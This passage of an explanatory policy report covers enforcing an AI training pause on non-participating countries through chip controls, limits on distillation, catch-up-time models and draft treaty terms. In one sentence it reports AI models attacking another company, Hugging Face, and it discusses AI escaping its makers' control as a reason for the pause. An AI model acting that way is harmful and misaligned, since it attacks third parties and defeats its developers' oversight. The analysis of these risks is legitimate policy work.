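# Enforcing an AI pause on countries that do not take part: chip controls, sabotage and the risk of war

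## What it means to enforce an AI pause on a country that stays out

An AI pause (or halt) is an agreed or self-imposed stop to the training of AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. People who call for one fear that developers will soon build systems they cannot control, or that terrorists and hostile governments will use such systems for cyberattacks and biological weapons. During a pause, companies could still sell their existing chatbots and coding tools, and researchers could still study how to make them safe. A slowdown is a weaker measure, under which developers keep advancing the frontier (the capability level of the best AI systems at a given date), but more slowly.

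Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, has adopted a pause. If one of them or a group of countries did, others might carry on. A country that has not joined a pause and continues AI development, openly or in secret, is an outsider, usually called a non-party in discussions of a treaty. Enforcing a pause on an outsider means making it stop or fall behind through offers, economic pressure or damage to its AI programme.

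### Why training needs so many chips

Developers train a large AI model by gradually adjusting billions or even trillions of internal numbers as the model processes an enormous amount of text, code and images. Each round of adjustment takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic. Computing power is the number of calculations available for training or running AI. Analysts measure the total used in a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. An AI chip is a processor built to do thousands of these calculations in parallel, far more than an ordinary processor can.

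California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to training runs larger than 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros). The H100, an advanced chip that the US company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can realistically sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost 8,000 years on one chip, about eight years on 1,000 chips, about nine and a half months on 10,000 and about a month on 100,000. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them together in large data centres with fast internal connections and a great deal of electricity.

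This is why proposals for enforcement so often begin with chips. They are physical goods, few companies can make the best ones, and a data centre that holds 100,000 of them is hard to hide. But chip controls only delay a country outside the pause. With a tenth of the chips, it needs ten times as long for the same run, and its engineers may meanwhile find ways to reach the same result with fewer calculations.

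### Why a single outsider could defeat a pause

One argument for enforcing a pause on countries that stay out is that if an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and escapes their control, the danger depends little on where it was built. In July 2026, models belonging to the US company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A much more capable system could do much more harm across borders, and a pause that binds nine out of ten leading developers leaves the tenth free to build one.

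A second argument is that an outsider that overtakes the countries that have paused could gain a commercial and military advantage over them. Governments that foresee this have a reason to leave the pause, or never to join it, well before the outsider has built anything dangerous. Chan (2026) wrote in a New York Times essay, *China is scared of AI*, that American AI companies know they cannot slow down alone, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have models nearly as powerful as theirs. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes President Donald Trump's rejection of a slowdown to the worry that the United States would lose ground to China.

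Both arguments are weaker when the outsider is further behind the frontier. An outsider two years behind does not undo a halt immediately, and two years of safety research may be what supporters of a pause wanted. Followers also learn from the leader's published work and products, so a halt at the frontier may slow them too. An outsider therefore matters most if it is close behind and has plenty of its own computing power.

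### Three cases

If the United States pauses AI development and China does not, the country outside the pause is a rival with nuclear weapons, capable AI developers and a growing chip industry. The United States has some leverage over China because American companies design the best AI chips, but China can retaliate against any pressure.

The United States and China may instead both pause while a third state does not. That state could be a middle-sized one that owns many chips and employs good engineers, or a small host country that supplies land and electricity while foreign companies own the data centres. Washington or Beijing could order its own companies to switch off their machines in a small host country, but would have to persuade or force a middle-sized state with its own chips to stop.

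In the remaining case, other countries want a pause and a superpower refuses. Those countries have some leverage through the supply of chips, because the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. But the Netherlands and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to use that leverage against it.

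### The means of pressure

From mildest to harshest, the means are these:

- Inducement: the countries in the pause offer the outsider something for joining, such as chips, AI services, investment or a promise of protection.
- Trade penalty: they impose tariffs or sanctions, or close their markets to the outsider's goods.
- Chip denial: they use export controls, legal rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or services to named countries or users, to keep AI chips and the machines for making them out of the outsider's hands.
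- Covert sabotage: they damage the outsider's programme by cyber or physical means and deny responsibility.
- Open force: they attack data centres, chip factories or power supplies with their armed forces.

How much each is worth depends on the case.

| Means | The US stops, China does not | The US and China stop, a third state does not | Others stop, a superpower refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | The US can offer chips, trade and its own restraint | Both powers can offer AI services, investment and protection | The coalition has little that a superpower lacks |
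| Trade penalty | Costly for both sides | Heavy pressure, with little risk of an equal reply | Serious only if many large economies act together |
| Chip denial | Already in force, though China makes chips of its own | Strong if both powers and their suppliers take part | Possible only through Dutch, Taiwanese and other suppliers |
| Covert sabotage | Possible, with a risk of retaliation in kind | Possible, with less risk | Open to few countries, at high risk |
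| Open force | Risk of war between nuclear powers | Feasible against a weak state, unless a strong ally protects it | No realistic option |

Force is therefore hardest to use against the countries most able to defeat a pause. The two powers could probably achieve a good deal against a third state without force, if they actually acted together.

Ordinary diplomacy already includes offers similar to the inducements that could support a pause. President Xi Jinping has offered to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities and proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform to the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Such offers could reward third states for joining a pause if China joined too, but while China stays out, they could help other countries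 outside the pause develop AI.

### Open outsiders and signatories that cheat

A country that stays out of a pause treaty breaks no promise, because under international law a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The country does not have to accept inspections, declare its chips or explain itself to the members. A signatory that cheats has accepted such duties and secretly violates them. Both cases have arisen under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, while North Korea joined, worked on a weapon anyway and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

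If a member cheats, the others must first detect it. They can use whatever inspection rights the treaty grants, and the need for secrecy limits how large a data centre the cheat dares to build. A country that stays out and builds openly can build as large a data centre as its chips and electricity allow. The members may know what it is doing and still have no legal ground to stop it, and a penalty that would look like law enforcement against a cheat may look like coercion against a country that never agreed to the treaty.

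### Positions in early December 2026

Much of the recent call for restraint comes from the AI industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, which he calls "pacing". His plan, as Homeland Security Newswire summarises it, starts with independent safety reviewers inside the companies, then sets common safety standards within democratic countries and ends with global agreements. China would therefore begin as an outsider. The plan also includes strict limits on exports of AI chips. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support.

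In November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of AI vastly more capable than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, which makes official American statements easy to misread.

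The Trump administration rejects a halt. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", but that the technology has "some bad elements" and needs careful management. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The United States therefore already restricts China's access to chips, but it does so to stay ahead. A later government that wanted to enforce a pause could use the same rules,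 but it would have to persuade Beijing that their purpose had changed.

China officially supports common rules for AI and opposes technology barriers, but none of the statements cited here commits it to slowing its own developers. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China wants AI governed mainly through the United Nations and is willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain" of export controls, yet Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack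 and were trained with sensitive data, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

The US and Chinese governments have a channel for discussing AI. They held a first dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a line of communication for AI incidents. But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

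Bessent expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident line or what would happen after an alert. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the date of the talks. No account of them had appeared in English- or Chinese-language news by 4 December, so it is unclear whether they took place.

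Trump and Xi did reach one understanding at the Shenzhen summit. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. VOA noted that the two governments left this out of their written statements, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers the use of AI in war and does not limit training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

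Chan suggests why talks with Beijing have not turned to a slowdown. The leading American companies concentrate on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI, and some of their leaders believe it could soon accelerate beyond human control. Chinese companies work on it too, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they think such acceleration is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and they focus more on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. They worry most about political and social risks, such as fake videos of leaders, chatbots that give forbidden answers about Taiwan, psychological dependence and unrest. A government that sees no imminent crisis has little reason to accept a slowdown, especially while its companies are trying to catch up with American ones.

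Chan also sees limited signs of change. Xi spoke of "loss of control" in July, and a senior Chinese cybersecurity official later cited the American incidents as a warning. The head of China's main security agency has said that critical infrastructure is now vulnerable to AI-led attacks. Chan's account relies on Chinese leaders' public statements and the rules they write, and they may worry more in private. But if he is right, denying China chips holds back its developers and also helps convince Beijing that the danger is remote, which weakens its reason to join a pause.

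## How fast an outsider catches up with a halted frontier

If the leading country halts its own AI developers, it has a limited time before an outsider reaches the frontier. That period is the outsider's catch-up time. Most published comparisons of American and Chinese AI instead give the lag, which is how long ago the leader's models were as good as the follower's are now. Analysts can estimate a lag from past test results, but a catch-up time is a forecast. It depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

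The two figures differ because a follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research with its own chips and engineers. It also gains from the leader's work, which analysts call diffusion, by reading publications, copying methods, stealing secrets, hiring the leader's staff or using distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Diffusion can be quick. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several other laboratories followed. But a follower can copy only what the leader has already done. Once the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of work to copy and has to close the rest of the gap through its own research.

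### From the lag to the catch-up time

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts this into a formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper from November 2026. Gan used AI software to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and reports checking all of the output.

The paper tests agreements such as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a research group, recommends and sets out as a detailed scenario in *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, halt AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the halt, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited centres. Without the plan, superintelligence in the scenario would have arrived in 2030. Larsen, who co-wrote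 *AI 2040*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

Gan's formula starts from the day the leader halts. Let G be the gap in capability on that day. The follower's own research moves it forward by a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. So the follower at first gains a + δG a month. As the gap shrinks, the part that comes from diffusion shrinks with it, while a stays the same. Adding up the months until the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

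T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u), where u = δG/a

Here ln is the natural logarithm and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader until then, its lag is G/(a + δG) months, which is how long the gap would take to close at the follower's initial speed. The catch-up time is the lag multiplied by (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, which is always greater than one and rises with u. So for a given lag, a follower that has relied more heavily on diffusion takes longer to catch up.

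If the lag is six months and u is about 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, and the follower catches up in about 12 months. If the initial gap is 100 points, the follower gains almost 17 points a month on the day of the halt, about 13 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months, but its gains from diffusion shrink as the gap closes. After six months it is still 31 points behind and gains only about 7.5 a month. Near the end it gains little more than 3.4 a month, so the last 31 points take another six months.

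Gan took the catch-up time of roughly 12 months from the AI Futures Project rather than deriving it from data. The project had also proposed a lead of four to eight months, and Gan worked backwards from the two figures to the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. With a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead implies a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. If Chinese developers depend on diffusion less than this, they would catch up sooner.

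In his September essay, Amodei stated a common rule of thumb that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). The formula gives the leader more time than that if the follower depends on diffusion. If the follower keeps pace by its own research alone, the leader has only about as much time as its lead, and less if the follower has as many chips as the leader.

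### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows to a speed ν without stopping can keep its lead for good if ν is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research. The gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ. If ν is smaller than a, this limit is negative and the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

In the example, the leader advanced by almost 17 points a month before it slowed down, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. So the leader could slow to about a fifth of its old speed without falling behind, but its lead would shrink almost to nothing, and so would the time it could later stop before the follower caught up. If the leader slowed to half its old speed, the gap would settle at about 37 points, and it could then stop completely for about seven months instead of 12.

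In a fuller version of Gan's model, computing power grows and better AI speeds up research. The leader can cut the share of its computing power used to make models more capable from 50% to about 0.86% and still stay ahead, but at 0.5% the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Such a small share is enough only because Gan assumes a weak follower, whose research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when both have equally capable models.

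### Why the time shrinks as computing power grows

The fuller version assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research. If both countries stop training better models but keep installing chips, the gap between their models stays the same, but the follower could close it faster with every month. In Gan's main case, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

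It shrinks further if the two countries are more alike in computing power. Gan calculated several cases, all with a six-month lag:

| Speed of the follower's own research, as a share of the leader's | Share of its initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (main case) | 81% | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 5.91 | 3.55 |
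| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| 100% (equal computing power) | 0% | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

The two right-hand columns apply to a country that stops and later restarts, whether by cheating in secret or by openly withdrawing from the agreement. An outsider that never stopped begins to catch up on the day of the halt, and the figures for the start already include the chips it adds along the way.

### Secret breakout by a member

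Gan uses these times in a game between two governments that have both signed a pause. Each prefers a joint pause to an open race, but would gain most by advancing in secret while the other waits. Gan gives the outcomes illustrative values: 2.5 for each if both pause, 3.2 for a country that breaks out successfully, 1.0 for each in an open race, and 0.6 for a country that waits while its rival advances. Both pay for inspections. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both race.

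A government has no incentive to cheat if the chance of discovery is at least 32%. At 32%, a cheat expects 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what it would get by complying. Inspectors have to discover the cheating before the cheat reaches the frozen frontier, so a shorter catch-up time requires more intensive inspections. Neither government will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from a pause compared with a race. At the price Gan chose for inspections, deterring cheating takes the full 1.5 once the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the governments would no longer pay for enough inspection to deter cheating.

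The date is very sensitive to the inputs. Cooperation remains possible until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, and is never possible if they cost twice as much. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date moves to month 10.9. An agreement that also commits both countries to the same safety research, with verification, could last until month 25.5. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and writes that no evidence guides the values that governments place on survival and on control over AI. The result shows only that cooperation is possible, and both countries might race anyway. At the minimum level of inspection, a secret breakout would still succeed about two times in three.

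Plan A's five-year halt is much longer than any of these periods, so it would need cheap inspections or other safeguards. The AI Futures Project is less worried about cheating. It estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project in its scenario would both stay hidden and progress fast enough. One reader objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China might gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project never won.

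The 18.9-month figure does not apply to an open outsider, which has signed nothing and has nothing to hide. The catch-up formula, the minimum speed for a leader that slows down, and the effects of cutting diffusion or the follower's own research still apply, because they concern only how quickly the follower advances. The leader is also in a better position than it would be against a cheat, because it knows from the first day that the outsider is advancing and can decide when to restart.

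Losing the lead need not be permanent either. In Gan's main case, if the leader waits three years, the follower overtakes it. But the leader then restarts with far more computing power and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Regaining the lead helps only if the follower had no chance to do lasting damage while it was ahead.

How much a pause reduces risk depends heavily on what happens to the outsider's own programme. In Gan's scenario, a full race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, which falls to 29% if the leader alone halts for 12 months and does safety research. This assumes that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's project. If the outsider's project instead runs to completion, the chance falls only from 99% to 94%. The percentages are inputs and outputs of an illustrative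 scenario, but the difference between the two cases is a reason to want the outsider to stop, even if the leader can stay ahead of it.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

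Other estimates from 2026 are mostly close to this, but they differ on whether the gap is shrinking or growing. In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In July Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might be growing to nine months, as the United States restricted chip rental abroad and distillation.

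By contrast, Stanford University's annual AI Index found that the best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But a difference in scores is a poor measure of the time lag between models, because when both are near the top of a test's scale, a delay of many months can show up as a few points.

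The lag also varies with the task. Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July, immediately ranked first in a public coding ranking. That month, a joint British and American assessment tested it on 41 recent vulnerabilities in software used by web browsers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models succeeded on about twenty of the vulnerabilities. Evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards for the comparison.

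ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, drew on several of these estimates in December to examine what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It starts from Epoch's estimate of a seven-month lead but adds about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models unreleased for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated from past improvements that such an advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. The actual lag is shorter, which IFP attributes mainly to distillation. It thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 months, or half of the lead. As ChinaTalk notes, the evidence for this is scarce, and IFP relied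 partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

The 13-month figure is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would equal a lead of 14 to 29 months, and Chinese developers would have made up about half to three quarters of it.

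Given China's computing power, Gan's 12 months looks somewhat optimistic for an American pause. Gan's follower does research as though it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power, whereas China has a sixteenth of America's, or about 6%. With Gan's diminishing returns, a sixteenth of the computing power gives a quarter of the research speed, if both countries devote the same share of it to research. That is close to the second row of the table above, in which the follower catches up in 9.1 months. The comparison is rough, since Gan's scale begins with AI that can already automate the engineering of AI systems, but it suggests that the United States could pause for most of a year before China caught up.

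### How much Chinese developers owe to distillation

American developers now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model makes an enormous number of attempts to solve problems by itself and learns from those that succeed. A competitor can skip some of this work by collecting the finished model's answers and training on them. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

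Chinese companies have collected answers from American models on a large scale. Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million interactions, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September Anthropic had accused five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages within five months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that American data centres generate the answers, which leaves the Chinese companies' own chips free for other uses. Once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model, others can distil from that developer's model.

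People who build models disagree about how much distillation helps a follower catch up. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the large gains come afterwards. If so, a follower still needs many chips of its own. Beren also thinks Chinese companies could hire experts at home to write equally good training data, and that they distil because it is much cheaper and less trouble. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster, but that the campaigns Anthropic described probably had very mixed results. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose writer visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, objects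 to blaming the whole country for what three laboratories did.

Chinese developers also make their own discoveries. Chan told a House committee in April that distillation can improve a model only so much and does not fully explain how Chinese companies built world-class models. DeepSeek, for example, invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in efficiency research, but argues that they mostly use that research to build imitations of American products.

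Some Chinese executives see imitation as a weakness. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade its AI division to distil outside models. According to a Chinese report that AI Under Heaven cites, he said that copying Anthropic's Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly let ByteDance surpass Claude. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that without more originality China would "forever be a follower".

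Because Chinese companies can innovate as well as imitate, they would continue past the halted frontier after catching up, though probably more slowly than American companies advance now. If they could only imitate, they would stop at the frontier and the pause would hold without any pressure. ChinaTalk doubts that a shortage of chips makes them more inventive, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments. Over time, new methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, which helps every outsider.

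### Cutting off diffusion

During a pause, companies would go on selling their existing models, so an outsider could go on distilling them. The halting country can limit this by restricting access, which by Gan's estimates would delay the outsider's catch-up by a few months. In Gan's main case, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for tighter chip controls, lengthens it to 13.5. For a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power and a six-month lag, Gan's formula gives about nine months if diffusion continues and about 13 if it stops completely on the day of the halt.

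Anthropic and OpenAI already try to stop outsiders from collecting their models' outputs for training, for commercial and security reasons. Both hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and use software that flags attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have reduced the amount of data collected by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says that its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now do so less than 1% of the time. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the barriers. Anthropic might also lose 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times.

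Competitors can get around these protections in several ways. Chinese middlemen resell access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding skills, because a customer sees every step when a model edits files and runs tests on their computer. A competitor can train on those steps and check the resulting code by running it. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is the skill Chinese companies have copied most, and a model also needs it to help with AI research.

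Governments can restrict access too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Washington soon reversed the decision, according to *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026).

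The episode shows that a government can stop the sale of a model within days. It was too short to show how much such an order would slow Chinese developers. It also gave allied governments a reason to want their own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these governments secure guarantees of access and keep downloadable models in reserve. A pause enforced this way could therefore turn some friendly countries into outsiders.

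Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would profit from both measures, but its range is consistent with the 13 months that IFP derives from computing power.

A simpler way to reduce diffusion is to release new models later. If a slowdown let American companies keep building but made them delay each release by an extra six months, Chinese companies would get the material to copy six months later, and ChinaTalk expects the gap to stay roughly the same or widen. Under limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research, it expects the United States to lose much of its lead, but probably not all. It concludes that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China. The frontier keeps moving in both cases, however, whereas a full halt would last only until an outsider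 caught up.

### Researchers and laboratories that move abroad

Access limits don't stop researchers from taking knowledge with them when they change laboratories, which Epoch AI lists as one of the ways methods spread. Fewer AI specialists were moving to the United States even before anyone proposed a binding halt. Stanford figures in The Next Web show that this migration has fallen by 89% since 2017, and SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* puts the fall in 2025 alone at 80%. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work.

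A halt would give some AI researchers in the United States a further reason to leave, because they could work on more capable models only elsewhere. Nobody can say how many would go, since no country has yet paused. Their departure would matter more than a leak of the same knowledge, because an engineer who moves brings the leader's methods and also adds to the outsider's own research, the part of its progress that does not fade.

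Whole laboratories would find it harder to move. A developer can rent offices abroad within weeks, but it also needs tens of thousands of chips there and the electricity to run them. The United States could refuse to license the export of the chips, but it would have less control over data centres already abroad, especially foreign-owned ones.

### Outsiders other than China

If the United States and China both stop, a middle-sized state starts closer to the frontier than its own research has brought it. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average only four months behind the closed ones, according to Epoch AI. A country with good engineers could start building on one of them on the first day of the pause.

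Beyond that point, an outsider's progress would depend on its own research, for which it has few chips. The United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states could train models at the leaders' pace. Suppose a state has a hundredth of the leader's computing power, starts four months behind and learns nothing further from the leader. By Gan's formula, it would reach the frontier in about 19 months if its computing power doubled every six months, and in about three years if it could not add any chips. So the two powers could gain much more time by denying such a state chips than by restricting its access to their models.

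A small country that hosts data centres has almost no research of its own, so how fast it catches up depends on who uses them. If American or Chinese companies own the data centres and obey the halt, the country makes no progress. If a foreign laboratory moves in and takes over the chips, the country becomes an outsider with that laboratory's skills.

If the United States refuses to join a pause that other countries have agreed on, it does not need to catch up, because it is already at the frontier. The other countries would fall further behind while American companies continued at full speed.

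## Treaty terms that reward joining and penalise staying out

Countries that agree on a pause can also agree on how to treat those that stay out. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that wants a worldwide halt because it expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. MIRI's *Summary* went through the draft's fifteen articles again in May 2026.

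The draft would limit training to far below the current frontier. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the size at which California's law begins to apply, and inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Members must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at realistic speeds, would need about five years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, while 1,000 would need about a month. A non-party could therefore exceed the limit with a fairly small data centre, although such a run would not by itself bring it near the frontier.

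The United States and China would found and jointly govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by both powers would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up, unless the two enforced it elsewhere. They expect nearly all other states to join once the two have agreed.

### What members gain and non-parties lose

A country outside the agreement can weaken it without coming close to superintelligence. In a post on such countries, MIRI points out that members must pay to monitor them, and that companies there can undercut competitors that bear compliance costs. Members might also secretly move research to them. All this gives undecided governments a reason to stay out too, so MIRI would rather turn non-parties into members than contain them indefinitely.

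The main reward for joining is access to the members' supervised data centres for useful AI applications. Poorer countries would also get technical help and have some of their costs paid. Membership would cost a small country little, because the United States and China would do most of the early monitoring and, under the draft, fund the regular budget. But MIRI doesn't say how much computing power members would get, and a government that hopes to build its own AI industry would want to know that and whether the two powers could later take it away.

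The penalties for staying out are more specific than the rewards for joining. Only members may own or operate the large groups of AI chips that the agreement covers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version, sets out the sales rules. It is published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty's agency would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and normally refuse sales to anyone else. It would judge sales of chipmaking machines case by case, even between members, because the buyer might later withdraw.

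That version also requires permission to sell non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. This technology dates from about 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones and computers. If members applied it strictly, it would damage a non-party's whole economy, and the members' own chip companies would lose customers.

MIRI also proposes import bans on AI services from countries outside the treaty, limits on raw materials, and wider sanctions and visa bans if these are not enough. The import bans would hurt a middle-sized state that exports software far more than a small country that rents land to foreign data centres. The small country would suffer more from losing access to new chips, because the data centres' foreign operators would have no reason to stay.

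MIRI expects a non-party's existing chips to break down or become obsolete. Breakdowns would reduce its stock with or without a pause, but obsolescence matters less during one. Chips become obsolete mainly because competitors buy better ones, and if frontier AI stops advancing, old chips can still help a non-party catch up.

Better methods would help a non-party as well. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a country with a hundredth of the members' computing power could make up the difference in a little over four years. An isolated country would probably take longer, because the past gains came from laboratories all over the world with far more chips.

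The agreement would need to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but Beijing would object to Taiwan joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The duty not to help

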